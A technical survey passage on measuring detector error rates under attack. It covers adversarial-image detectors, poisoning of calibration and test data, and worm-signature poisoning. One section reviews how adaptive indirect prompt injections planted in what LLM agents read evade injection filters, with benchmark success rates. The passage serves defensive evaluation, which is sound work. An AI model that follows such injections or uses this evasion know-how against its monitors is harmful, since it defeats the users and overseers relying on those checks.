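"Evaded" means an FNR at or close to 100%. That figure alone is weak evidence, because these attacks had no limit on how much they could change an image. The extra distortion a detector forces is the better measure of what it achieved. On CIFAR-10 the detectors achieved little that mattered, since the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals. On MNIST, the last two detectors in the table forced changes large enough that a person might begin to notice them. Carlini and Wagner considered the randomised detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

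Their work on that detector also shows how much the result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's persistence. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, they would have published an FNR of 40%. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the parameters secret did not help much either. Attackers who had only similar training data still succeeded 98% of the time against the retrained classifier on MNIST. Their changes to the images were 4% larger than those the same kind of attacker needed against an undefended classifier.

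Some of the detectors had learned a quirk of the MNIST digit pictures. Ordinary MNIST digits have almost perfectly black borders, and typical attacks leave faint traces there, which one detector was in effect detecting. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the difference disappeared. The detector that compares features did even worse on CIFAR-10, where it rated the adversarial image as more natural than the original 80% of the time.

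Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at an FPR of 1%, and preferably a whole ROC curve. They don't always do this themselves, since for several detectors they give a detection rate without an FPR. Where they give both, the FPR is 28% or 40%, which is far too high to be usable. The malware scanner in section one produced mostly false alarms at an FPR of only 1%.

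### The thirteen defences of 2020

Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had faced an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general. However, they reported every defence they had selected, and all but one of the original teams agreed that the attacks worked; the remaining team did not reply.

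The thirteen defenses include both classifiers and detectors. The clearest error rates come from a statistical test that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, which is an FNR of 28.6%. The first attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried raised the FNR to 83%. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise did worse, with an FNR of 90%. Each added check is another chance of a false alarm, so every check has to be less sensitive to keep the overall FPR the same. The final attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images while still flagging some ordinary ones.

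A speech detector from the same group of thirteen compares the transcript of a recording's opening with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks with limited success. In a re-test, every attack succeeded, and the median change to the sound wave was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

Another defence combined a randomised classifier with a step that rejects unusual outputs. An attack aimed only at the classifier also got past the rejection step most of the time. The detector caught 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered photographs. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the digit classifier's randomness made it misclassify some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. Testing a randomised detector by submitting each input once measures the error rate for a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to make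 many.

The earlier adaptive tests often missed these weaknesses because the designers had reused an attack built against a different defence or had stopped the search too early. One team reported 48.4% robust accuracy for a group of classifiers working together. Better settings for the same standard attack cut this to 10%, and further attacks brought it to zero. In another case, the designers' adaptive attack reduced accuracy to about 57%, compared with 63.4% for an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues regard such a small gap as a warning sign. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the model reached with no defence.

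### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

Re-testing defences one at a time is slow. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a check that uses only the published figures and requires no attack.

Take a detector that gives each image either a class label or a rejection. Tramèr calls it robust on an image *x* at distance ε if two things hold:

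- It gives *x* itself the correct label.
- It gives every image within distance ε of *x* either the correct label or a rejection.

Rejecting the unaltered *x* counts as a failure, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. A detector's robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust.

Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and has at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image *x′*, the classifier works as follows:

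1. Run the detector on *x′*. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects *x′*, search all images within ε/2 of *x′* for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved *x* by at most ε/2 to get *x′*. Every image in the search lies within ε/2 of *x′*, and so within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*. The detector is robust on *x* at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the correct label. The search always finds an accepted image, because *x* itself is in range and the detector accepts it. The classifier therefore labels *x′* correctly. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

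The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, which may include unaltered images. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255. The detector built from it would have a robust accuracy of at least 79% at 8/255, but it might reject or mislabel up to 21% of unaltered images.

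To apply the check, Tramèr converts published error rates into a lower limit on robust accuracy with detection:

1 − (FPR + FNR + the classifier's ordinary error rate).

One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have an FPR of up to 20%, an FNR of up to 19% under L2 attacks of size 4.0, and an ordinary error rate of 5%. Together, these figures imply robust accuracy of at least 56%. If they were correct, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at size 2.0 would exist, but the best one known reached 10%. The designers had used an adaptive attack, but it was evidently too weak. The same team's MNIST figures are even harder to believe, because the attack budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker could have swapped one for the other.

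Of 14 published detectors, the results reported for 12 implied a classifier much better than the best then available, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks. Some other papers could not be checked because they gave only the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't determine the FPR and FNR at any threshold.

The theorem doesn't prove that these 12 claims were false. The classifier it describes is impractical, because step 2 requires searching a huge space of images for every rejected input, which is infeasible for a neural network. A true claim would therefore imply that a very slow robust classifier exists, and nobody has shown that to be impossible. Tramèr doubts the claims because extra computing time during classification has not been known to make classifiers more robust. Lack of data seems to be the obstacle,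 since training against attacks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the *training* images of CIFAR-10. This argument from experience is plausible, but a new method could overturn it.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust either. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise test that Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0% detection. Its designers' figures implied at least 66% robust accuracy at 8/255, which seemed plausible because classifiers reached 79% at half that distance, but the claim was wrong. The check flags claims that imply a better classifier than any available at the time, so it catches fewer false claims as classifiers improve. Based on the figures in the previous section, a detector would have to claim more than about 68% at 16/255 to imply a better classifier than any of the 20 that Scionis and colleagues tested.

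The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule behind the sum ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size, a count of neighbouring changed pixels, doesn't obey it. Instructions hidden in a web page have no obvious distance of this kind, so claims about detecting them have to be judged by testing.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's reading

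A language-model agent carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, for example to read email or make a payment. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review, hoping the agent will follow them. Some defences are detectors that check what the agent reads for injected text and remove whatever they classify as an instruction.

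Most tests of these defences have used fixed, handwritten injections. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such an attack with one that adapts. It used six suites of simulated tasks, including banking, travel and coding, and tested ten defences on five target models, with extra tests on one frontier model. A second language model revised each injection over six rounds. This model was given only the success rate of its earlier attempts, not which defence was running, so it had far less information than the attackers in the 2017 and 2020 studies.

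The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent does what the injection asks. These are some of the results for the banking, Slack and travel tasks of AgentDojo, an older benchmark on which AutoDojo builds:

| Defence | Agent's model | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0 | 4.6 |
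| ProtectAI (filter) | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter (filter) | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions) | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions) | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The first row is the most worrying because an operator who had tested PIGuard only on the fixed injections would have seen a perfect result. The last row shows why it helps to also run the agent without a defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on undefended Claude-Haiku-4.5, so any defence would have looked excellent on that model.

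An attack succeeds only if the filter misses the injection and the agent then follows it, so the attack success rate is not the filter's FNR. If a filter blocks everything it flags, its FNR is at least as high as the success rate, and may be much higher if the agent follows few of the injections that get through. The attack success rates of 28.0% and 4.6% with PIGuard could come from similar FNRs if one of the two models it protected follows injections more often than the other.

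The average also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted the users' requests by how much they left open. Some named the action and every detail, some left details such as the payee to be read from a file, and some left the action itself open ("do all the tasks on my list"). Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those with an open action. In the second kind of task, the injection can pass for ordinary data, so a filter looking for text that resembles an instruction has little to find. Defences that limit what the agent may do held up better: for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. (Some of the AutoDojo team also designed ROPE, so an outside test of it would be welcome.)

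A real attacker could do better than these figures suggest. Against some weak defences the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues required every adapted injection to differ from the originals. A real attacker would just keep the originals. Given the same number of attempts, AutoDojo succeeded more often than four earlier adaptive attacks against most defences. Its success rate against DataFilter was 33.4%, compared with 5.7% for the best of the four. But one of the four did better against DRIFT, and another tied with AutoDojo against ROPE. In October 2025 Nasr and others had already shown, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, that attackers with full knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power could break many published defences.

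Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classified 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions. In such an attack, an injection might get an agent to store a false note in its memory and act on it weeks later. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the finding that no such benchmark exists is less likely to be wrong.

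### The missing false-positive rate

AutoDojo measures how much a defence disrupts an agent's normal work by the change in clean utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no injection. PIGuard and ProtectAI, the filters that looked strongest, cut clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions, also lowered clean utility, from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude-Haiku-4.5.

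Clean utility matters to the user, but the FPR can't be inferred from it. If an agent reads five harmless documents in a task and the filter wrongly flags 10% of such documents, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The task may then fail, or the agent may manage without the missing text. Quite different FPRs could therefore cause the same loss of utility, and an operator whose agent reads fifty documents per task can't predict the loss from a test with five per task.

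The reverse mistake is to quote a detection rate with no FPR. Suppose a filter stops 95% of injections but wrongly flags 40% of harmless documents. With five harmless documents per task, it would flag at least one in 92% of tasks. If 10 documents in 10,000 carried an injection, the filter would raise about 4,000 alarms, of which fewer than 10 would be real. If an operator could tolerate an FPR of only 1% and could not change the filter's threshold, they would have to apply it to one document in forty, picked at random, and it would then stop only 2.4% of injections.

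### Can software do the attacking?

Adaptive testing takes experts a lot of work, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate it, because each defence had needed its own approach. AutoAttack runs without tuning, but it does not adapt to a detector placed beside the classifier. AutoDojo suggests that the 2020 conclusion was too strong for injected text, where a language model can rewrite an attack and try again.

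*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do the experts' job of breaking image defences. Each agent received a description of a defence and its code, and had to produce images that defeated it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those taken from real research code. Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

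For the first version of the *AutoAdvExBench* paper (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues narrowed over 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from a self-study course. The real defences are therefore limited to those with usable code, which may not be typical. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of them, so a model could have seen the answer during training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

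In that first version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. The later figure of 37% comes from several agents combined, so the increase doesn't measure progress in a single system. Both figures date from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

When an automated agent with a 37% success rate breaks a defence, anyone can confirm the result by running the altered images, but the tester learns little when the agent fails. Suppose experts could break 90 of 100 defences and the agent breaks 37 of those. Of the 63 that survive, 53 (about 84%) are still breakable. A developer could use such an agent to discard bad defences cheaply before paying for an expert, but could not treat its failure as a measurement of the false negative rate.

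## How poisoned samples change a measured error rate

Developers use data to train a detector, set its threshold and measure its error rates. They often split one pool of data at random into training, calibration and test sets for these steps, so an attacker who gets samples into the pool will usually have some in each set. Poisoned training data change the detector's scores, while poisoned calibration data change only the threshold. Poisoned test data change the measured error rates without affecting the detector.

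We can quantify each effect using a hypothetical detector. Its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for benign inputs and 3 for harmful ones. The builder wants an FPR of 1%, so the threshold is 2.33, the score that 1% of benign inputs exceed. About 25% of harmful inputs score below 2.33, so the FNR is about 25%. Real scores rarely fit normal distributions this well. The FPR formulas below hold for any continuous distribution of scores, but the FNR figures depend on the two normal distributions assumed here.

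### Training data

The mildest form of training poison is random mislabelling. Let *a* be the share of harmful-labelled samples that are really benign, and *b* the share of benign-labelled samples that are really harmful. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, work out what happens to an ideal learner with unlimited data. Such a learner computes an input's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the input occurs among harmful samples than among benign ones, and flags the input if the ratio exceeds a cutoff γ. As long as *a* + *b* < 1, the ratio learned from mislabelled data puts all inputs in the same order as the true ratio, so the ROC curve stays the same. The cutoff that gives the same verdicts, however, moves from γ to

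λ = (*a* + γ(1 − *a*)) / (1 − *b* + γ*b*).

For the invented detector, the threshold of 2.33 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 11.9. Suppose *a* is 5%, *b* is 2%, and the builder, unaware of the mislabelling, keeps the cutoff at 11.9. Solving the formula for γ shows that the detector now flags only inputs whose true ratio exceeds 16.4, which means a score above 2.43. The FPR falls to 0.75% and the FNR rises to 28.5%. With a stricter cutoff of 50, the detector would flag nothing, because the learned ratio can never exceed (1 − *a*)/*b* = 47.5.

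Resetting the threshold on clean benign data would restore the original 1% and 25%, because the order of the inputs has not changed. When an attacker chooses the training samples, resetting the threshold only partly helps, because well-chosen samples can change the order too. Later sections show this for spam filters and malware detectors.

When a detector's training data are poisoned, clean calibration data can still protect one of its two error rates. Conformal prediction methods use held-out data to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate, whatever model produces the scores. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, point out that training poison cannot break this guarantee as long as the calibration data and later inputs come from the same source, because the model is fixed before calibration. If the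 guaranteed rate is the FPR, poisoning can then do damage only by raising the FNR. They mention one exception, which is that an attacker who knows the calibration samples could train the model to behave differently on them than on new inputs.

### Calibration data

Suppose the builder ranks 10,000 supposedly benign samples by score and puts the threshold at the 100th highest. If 50 of them come from an attacker and score higher than all the others, the threshold moves up to the 50th highest score among the 9,950 genuine samples. The detector then flags only about 0.5% of genuine benign inputs.

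In general, let α be the FPR that the builder wants and δ the attacker's share of the calibration set. If all the attacker's samples score above the threshold, the builder flags δ + (1 − δ) × FPR of the set and adjusts the threshold until this equals α. The true FPR is therefore

FPR = (α − δ) / (1 − δ).

| Attacker's share of the calibration set | Threshold | True FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.00% | 25.0% |
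| 0.1% | 2.37 | 0.90% | 26.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.57 | 0.50% | 33.5% |
| 0.9% | 3.09 | 0.10% | 53.5% |
| 0.99% | 3.72 | 0.01% | 76.3% |

An attacker who supplies at least 1% of the samples sets the threshold. If the attacker supplies 100 of the 10,000 samples and those score highest, the 100th highest score is the attacker's lowest, and the attacker can make it as high as the detector's scale allows.

The builder may not notice any of this. If the benign test samples come from the same contaminated pool, then at δ = 0.5% the measured FPR is the planned 1%, because half of the "false alarms" are the attacker's samples. The only sign of a problem is the FNR, and recognizing it requires trusted harmful samples and knowing what the FNR should have been.

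Poisoned samples with very low scores barely raise the true FPR. They enlarge the calibration set but aren't flagged, so (1 − δ) × FPR = α and the true FPR is α / (1 − δ). At δ = 0.5%, it rises from 1% to 1.005%. To double the FPR this way, an attacker would need to supply half of the calibration set.

In *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (October 2026) derived the same two limits for intervals around numerical predictions, where calibration uses the size of past prediction errors instead of a harm score. They also assume a contamination rate below α. Their bounds separate chance error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows, from an effect of contamination that remains however many samples the builder collects. In the running example, with 1,000 clean calibration samples, chance alone typically moves the true FPR by about 0.3 percentage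 points, so five poisoned samples would be hard to notice. With 10,000 samples, chance moves it by about 0.1 points, but 0.5% contamination still moves it by half a point.

Zhang and colleagues also show that contamination can move the threshold furthest where clean scores are sparse. Clean scores are sparse near the strict thresholds that detectors need for a very low FPR, which builders choose because of base rates. At an FPR of 10%, by contrast, contamination of 0.5% would raise the invented detector's FNR only from 4.3% to 4.5%.

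### How much damage do ordinary outliers do?

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied calibration sets that contain a few harmful samples by accident. Their detector compares a new input's score with the scores of *n* calibration samples and computes a conformal p-value,

*p* = (1 + number of calibration samples scoring at least as high) / (1 + *n*).

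It flags the input if *p* ≤ α. With a clean calibration set, this keeps the FPR at or below α. With *n*₀ genuine benign samples and *n*₁ outliers, they prove that

FPR ≤ α − (*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − *F*),

where *F* is the average share of the outliers that score at or below the threshold. Putting in *n*₀ = 9,950, *n*₁ = 50 and α = 1% gives an upper limit of 0.503% when all the outliers score high (*F* = 0) and 1.005% when they all score low (*F* = 1). These are the figures from the simpler argument above. Bashari and colleagues warn that an attacker could raise the FPR with low-scoring samples. They are right, but by this formula the increase is tiny unless the attacker supplies a large part of the set.

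They then tested the effect on six image data sets, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the benign inputs and pictures from other collections as the outliers. The target false positive rate was 1%. Every calibration method used the same detector, which was trained on contaminated data, so the differences between the methods' results come from calibration alone.

| Outliers in the calibration set | FPR, set left as it is | Extra detections from a perfectly clean set | FPR after deleting the top scores | FPR after checking 50 samples by hand | Extra detections from the hand check |
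|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

At 5% contamination, the same detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a clean calibration set. Even so, accidental outliers do far less damage than an attacker could. An attacker who could push every sample in that 5% above the genuine scores would control the threshold. Here, the imperfect detector gave many of the outliers ordinary scores, which were too low to do harm.

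Deleting the highest-scoring samples before calibrating overcorrects for poisoning because some of them are genuine. If the invented detector's calibration set were unpoisoned and the builder deleted the top 0.5% as a precaution, the FPR would be about 1.5%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the 50 highest-scoring samples and delete only the outliers. This recovered nearly all the lost detections at 1% and 3% contamination.

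Their experiments don't cover one way an attacker could get past hand labelling. A careful expert would correctly label one of the benign adversarial examples from section one as benign and keep it in the calibration set, where its high score would continue to push up the threshold. Because the label is right, the expert would need to know where the example came from to keep it out.

### Calibrating on several separate sets

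Scholten and Günnemann limit the effect of a few poisoned samples by splitting the calibration data into parts. They worked with image classifiers that output a list of possible classes, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They use each part to set a separate threshold, which gives a separate list. Each sample belongs to only one part, so it can corrupt only one of these lists, and the final list keeps only the classes that appear in enough of them.

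With 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts, over 93% of test images were guaranteed not to lose a class from their lists if any four calibration images were poisoned. Over 87% were guaranteed not to gain a class if any fifteen were poisoned. Splitting the training data among 100 classifiers, each trained on its own part, gave much weaker guarantees. With four poisoned training images, only about 34% of test images were guaranteed not to lose a class. These guarantees cover the worst case, so a real attack might do less damage.

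A detector's builder could similarly let several thresholds vote, each set on a separate part of the benign data. Each part needs at least 1/α − 1 samples, where α is the error rate. This is 9 samples for a 10% error rate but 99 for an FPR of 1%, so 22 parts would need at least 2,178 benign samples. The guarantee also covers a fixed number of poisoned samples, not a share of the data. An attacker who controls 0.5% of a 10,000-sample set has 50 samples, enough to poison all 22 parts.

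Some defenders alter calibration data on purpose. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves that the accuracy of prediction sets on later inputs never falls as the attack applied to the calibration set gets stronger. A defender can therefore calibrate on attacked inputs to prepare for attacks after deployment. The analogous step for a detector would be to calibrate on altered benign inputs, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. A poisoner forces the same tradeoff on the defender.

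A threshold can also miss its target FPR because ordinary traffic has changed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines this for detectors that check a language model's internal state for signs of a jailbreak, an attempt to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules. It holds the detector fixed and compares the intended FPR with the actual FPR on a second set of benign prompts. In a separate test, it changes the detector's reference samples and recalibrates the threshold each time, to separate changes in how the detector ranks inputs from changes in the threshold. A builder who suspects poisoning also needs to separate these changes, because either could produce an FPR of 0.5% where 1% was intended.

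### Test data with random label errors

Now suppose the detector is already trained, with a true FPR of 1% and a true FNR of 10%, and only the test set is contaminated. As before, 5% of the harmful-labelled samples are benign (*a*), 2% of the benign-labelled samples are harmful (*b*), and the labelling errors are random.

Of 10,000 benign-labelled samples, 9,800 are benign and the detector flags 98 of them. The other 200 are harmful and it flags 180. The tester counts 278 false positives and reports an FPR of 2.78%, although the detector was right about nearly two thirds of them. Of 10,000 harmful-labelled samples, the detector misses 950 of the 9,500 harmful ones and lets through 495 of the 500 benign ones, for a reported FNR of 14.45%. In symbols:

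- Observed FPR = (1 − *b*) × FPR + *b* × (1 − FNR)
- Observed FNR = (1 − *a*) × FNR + *a* × (1 − FPR)

A perfect detector would therefore show an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 5% on this test set. A detector tuned to an observed FPR of 1% would have to miss at least half of all harmful inputs, because each mislabelled harmful input it catches counts as a false positive.

Comparisons between detectors can go wrong too. A worse detector with an FPR of 1.5% and an FNR of 60% would show an observed FPR of 2.27%, and so would appear to raise fewer false alarms than the good one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that some measures keep their order. The balanced error, which is the average of the two rates, becomes

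(1 − *a* − *b*) × true balanced error + (*a* + *b*) / 2,

and the area under the ROC curve changes by the same formula. Random mislabelling squeezes every detector's score towards one half, so the better detector stays ahead. An operator who has a fixed tolerance for false alarms still needs the FPR itself.

If the tester knows *a* and *b*, the two equations are easy to solve. Blanchard and colleagues give the solution in one form and Menon and colleagues as a matrix inverse, which comes to:

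- FPR = [(1 − *a*)(observed FPR − *b*) + *b*(observed FNR − *a*)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)
- FNR = [*a*(observed FPR − *b*) + (1 − *b*)(observed FNR − *a*)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With the figures above, the first formula gives (0.95 × 0.0078 + 0.02 × 0.0945) / 0.93 = 1%, and the second gives 10%. The formulas fail when *a* + *b* = 1, because the two labelled groups are then identical mixtures and the labels carry no information.

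The correction is sensitive to small errors in *b* well before that point. A tester who believed that *b* was 1% would calculate an FPR of 1.9%, and one who believed it was 3% would calculate 0.08%. When the true FPR is low, such an error can affect the calculated FPR more than the detector's performance does.

Blanchard and colleagues show that a tester can sometimes estimate *a* and *b* from the mislabelled data. They were motivated by the problem of building a radiation detector to tell neutrons from gamma rays when physicists cannot obtain a pure sample of either. The method looks for a kind of input that is practically never benign, such as one with an extremely high score. Any such inputs labelled benign must be label errors, and their frequency relative to harmful-labelled ones gives *b* / (1 − *a*), which is about 0.021 here. A kind of input that is practically never harmful gives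 *a* / (1 − *b*) in the same way, and the two ratios determine both unknowns. The method requires the errors to be random. If an attacker added only harmful files with middling scores to the benign-labelled data, there would be no label errors among the extreme scores, and the estimate of *b* would be close to zero.

### Labels that share the detector's blind spots

Even without an attacker, label errors are often not random. A file designed to get past the antivirus products that supply malware labels may well get past the detector under test too. Suppose the labelling tools miss 100 of 1,000 harmful files, and the detector misses the same 100 plus another 100 of the remaining 900. The tester counts 100 misses among the 900 files labelled harmful and reports an FNR of 11.1%, when the true figure is 20%. The 100 files that both the tools and the detector missed are labelled benign, so they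 count as correct verdicts.

Medical researchers have long had this problem, because they judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, re-examined a widely used rapid COVID-19 test that had an apparent FNR of 15.4% when compared with laboratory PCR tests. If PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović calculates, the rapid test's true FNR in that study was between 20% and 23.9%. The higher figure applies if the rapid test missed every infected person whom PCR missed, because it then detected 84.6% of the 90% of infections that PCR detected, or 76.1% of all infections.

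Unlike the random label errors in the previous example, which made the detector look worse than it was, shared errors make a detector look better than it is. A tester who applied the random-error correction to labels with shared errors would therefore move the FNR in the wrong direction.

### When the attacker picks the test samples

An attacker need not produce errors that follow any pattern. From here on, let *b* be the share of the benign-labelled test samples that the attacker supplied, whatever they contain. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, asked what anyone can conclude from data of this sort. Their answer is a range:

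(observed FPR − *b*) / (1 − *b*) ≤ true FPR ≤ observed FPR / (1 − *b*),

cut off at 0 and 1. Take 10,000 benign-labelled samples, 200 of them from the attacker, with 278 flagged. If the detector flagged all 200 of the attacker's samples, it flagged 78 of the 9,800 genuine ones, an FPR of 0.80%. If it flagged none of the 200, the FPR is 278 / 9,800, or 2.84%. Both cases produce the same test result, and a larger test set with the same contamination would not narrow the range. For the scanner in section one, which examines 999,000 benign files, the two ends mean about 8,000 and about 28,000 false alarms.

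The same reasoning applies to the false negative rate (FNR). If the observed FNR is 14.45% and the attacker supplied 5% of the samples labelled harmful, the true FNR is between 9.9% and 15.2%.

The range assumes that the attacker can only add samples. Horowitz and Manski also consider errors that can affect any part of the data, including the most informative part. An attacker who could replace 200 chosen samples might replace 200 genuine false positives with harmless files that the detector doesn't flag. The true FPR could then be as high as the observed rate plus *b*, or 4.78%, and as low as 0.78%. A tester needs to know whether outsiders can delete or displace samples as well as submit them.

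If nobody knows *b*, the data alone do not limit the true FPR at all. In practice the tester has to assume some maximum. With an observed FPR of 2.78% and an attacker who can only add samples, the range depends on that maximum as follows:

| Largest share the attacker could have supplied | Lowest possible true FPR | Highest possible true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.29% | 2.79% |
| 1% | 1.80% | 2.81% |
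| 2% | 0.80% | 2.84% |
| 5% | 0% | 2.93% |
| 10% | 0% | 3.09% |

Poisoning hardly moves the upper bound on the true false positive rate (FPR), so a tester who only has to show that the FPR is below 3.1% can do so even if a tenth of the samples are hostile. Adding samples can make a sound detector look bad much more easily than it can make a bad one look sound. If a detector's true FPR is 1%, an attacker who controls 2% of the benign-labelled set could raise the observed rate to 2.98% but lower it only to 0.98%. This would be more useful to a vendor of a rival product than to a malware writer.

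The lower end is the problem for anyone who wants to know whether a high observed FPR is real. Horowitz and Manski quote an estimate from the statistical literature that 1% to 10% of routine data contain gross errors, and by 5% the table no longer gives a useful lower end. Checking part of the data can help, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this field, describes later work that extends the bounds to partly verified data. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen benign-labelled samples and finds no harmful ones, the tester can be 95% confident that harmful samples make up less than 1% of the set. But the expert would pass an attacker's benign adversarial examples. To bound their share, the tester needs records of where the samples came from. If 9,700 of the 10,000 came from computers that the tester controls and 300 from a public upload page, *b* is at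 most 3%, provided that the attacker had no access to those computers.

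## Spam filters and network monitors trained on attacker-supplied data

Some of the earliest measurements of how carefully chosen training samples affect a detector date from 2006 to 2012 and cover worm detectors, a spam filter and network monitors. In most of these experiments, the attacks worked without any mislabeled samples.

### Worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that automatically wrote detection rules, called signatures, for new worms. One of these systems, Polygraph, compared a pool of harmful captured network traffic with an innocuous pool and looked for strings of bytes that distinguished the harmful one. A slow but reliable check could first sort the traffic into the two pools, for example by running a server and watching whether a sample took it over. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and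 Song (2006) attacked Polygraph, which they had designed.

One of Polygraph's learning methods, the conjunction learner, collects every string that appears in all the harmful samples and flags only traffic that contains the whole set. A worm needs certain bytes to exploit its target, so the signature should shrink to those bytes as samples arrive. But an attacker can pad the worm with useless strings. Any that happen to appear in all the captured samples become part of the signature, and later copies without them go undetected. This raises the FNR but not the FPR, because each extra string makes the signature harder to match.

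Suppose each copy of the worm contains each of *m* useless strings with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about *m* × *p*^*s* of these strings are still common to all of them. A new copy matches the signature only if it contains every one, so

FNR = 1 − *p*^(*m* × *p*^*s*).

With 400 strings and *p* = 0.995, a signature learned from 100 samples still requires about 242 useless strings and misses about 70% of new copies. After 500 samples, it requires about 33 and misses 15%. Tests with a real exploit matched the formula's predictions.

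The worm keeps spreading during the delay. In a simulation with a million vulnerable machines, an unpadded worm infected 4,990 (0.5%) before Polygraph had a correct signature. A worm with random padding infected 305,000, and one that dropped a useless string each time the defenders updated the signature infected 330,000. The simulation assumed that every new signature reached all machines instantly, so a real worm would probably infect more. Hamsa, a rival system that stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false positives, missed 5% of copies where Polygraph missed 70%.

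Polygraph's other main method, naive Bayes, scores each string by dividing the share of harmful samples that contain it by the share of innocuous samples that do. It multiplies the scores of all the strings found in an input and sets the threshold so that it flags no more than a chosen share of the innocuous pool. Attackers can benefit from padding the worm with strings that occur together in a small part of ordinary traffic, but not with strings that never occur there, which only raise the worm's score.

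In an invented case, ten such strings appear together in 5% of innocuous samples and nowhere else in that pool. Each worm contains three of them at random, so each string occurs in 30% of worms and has a ratio of 6. An innocuous sample containing all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the worm's essential bytes occur in one innocuous sample in 10,000, a worm scores 6³ × 10,000, or about 2.2 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm therefore also flags 5% of innocuous samples, and collecting more samples of the worm doesn't change this.

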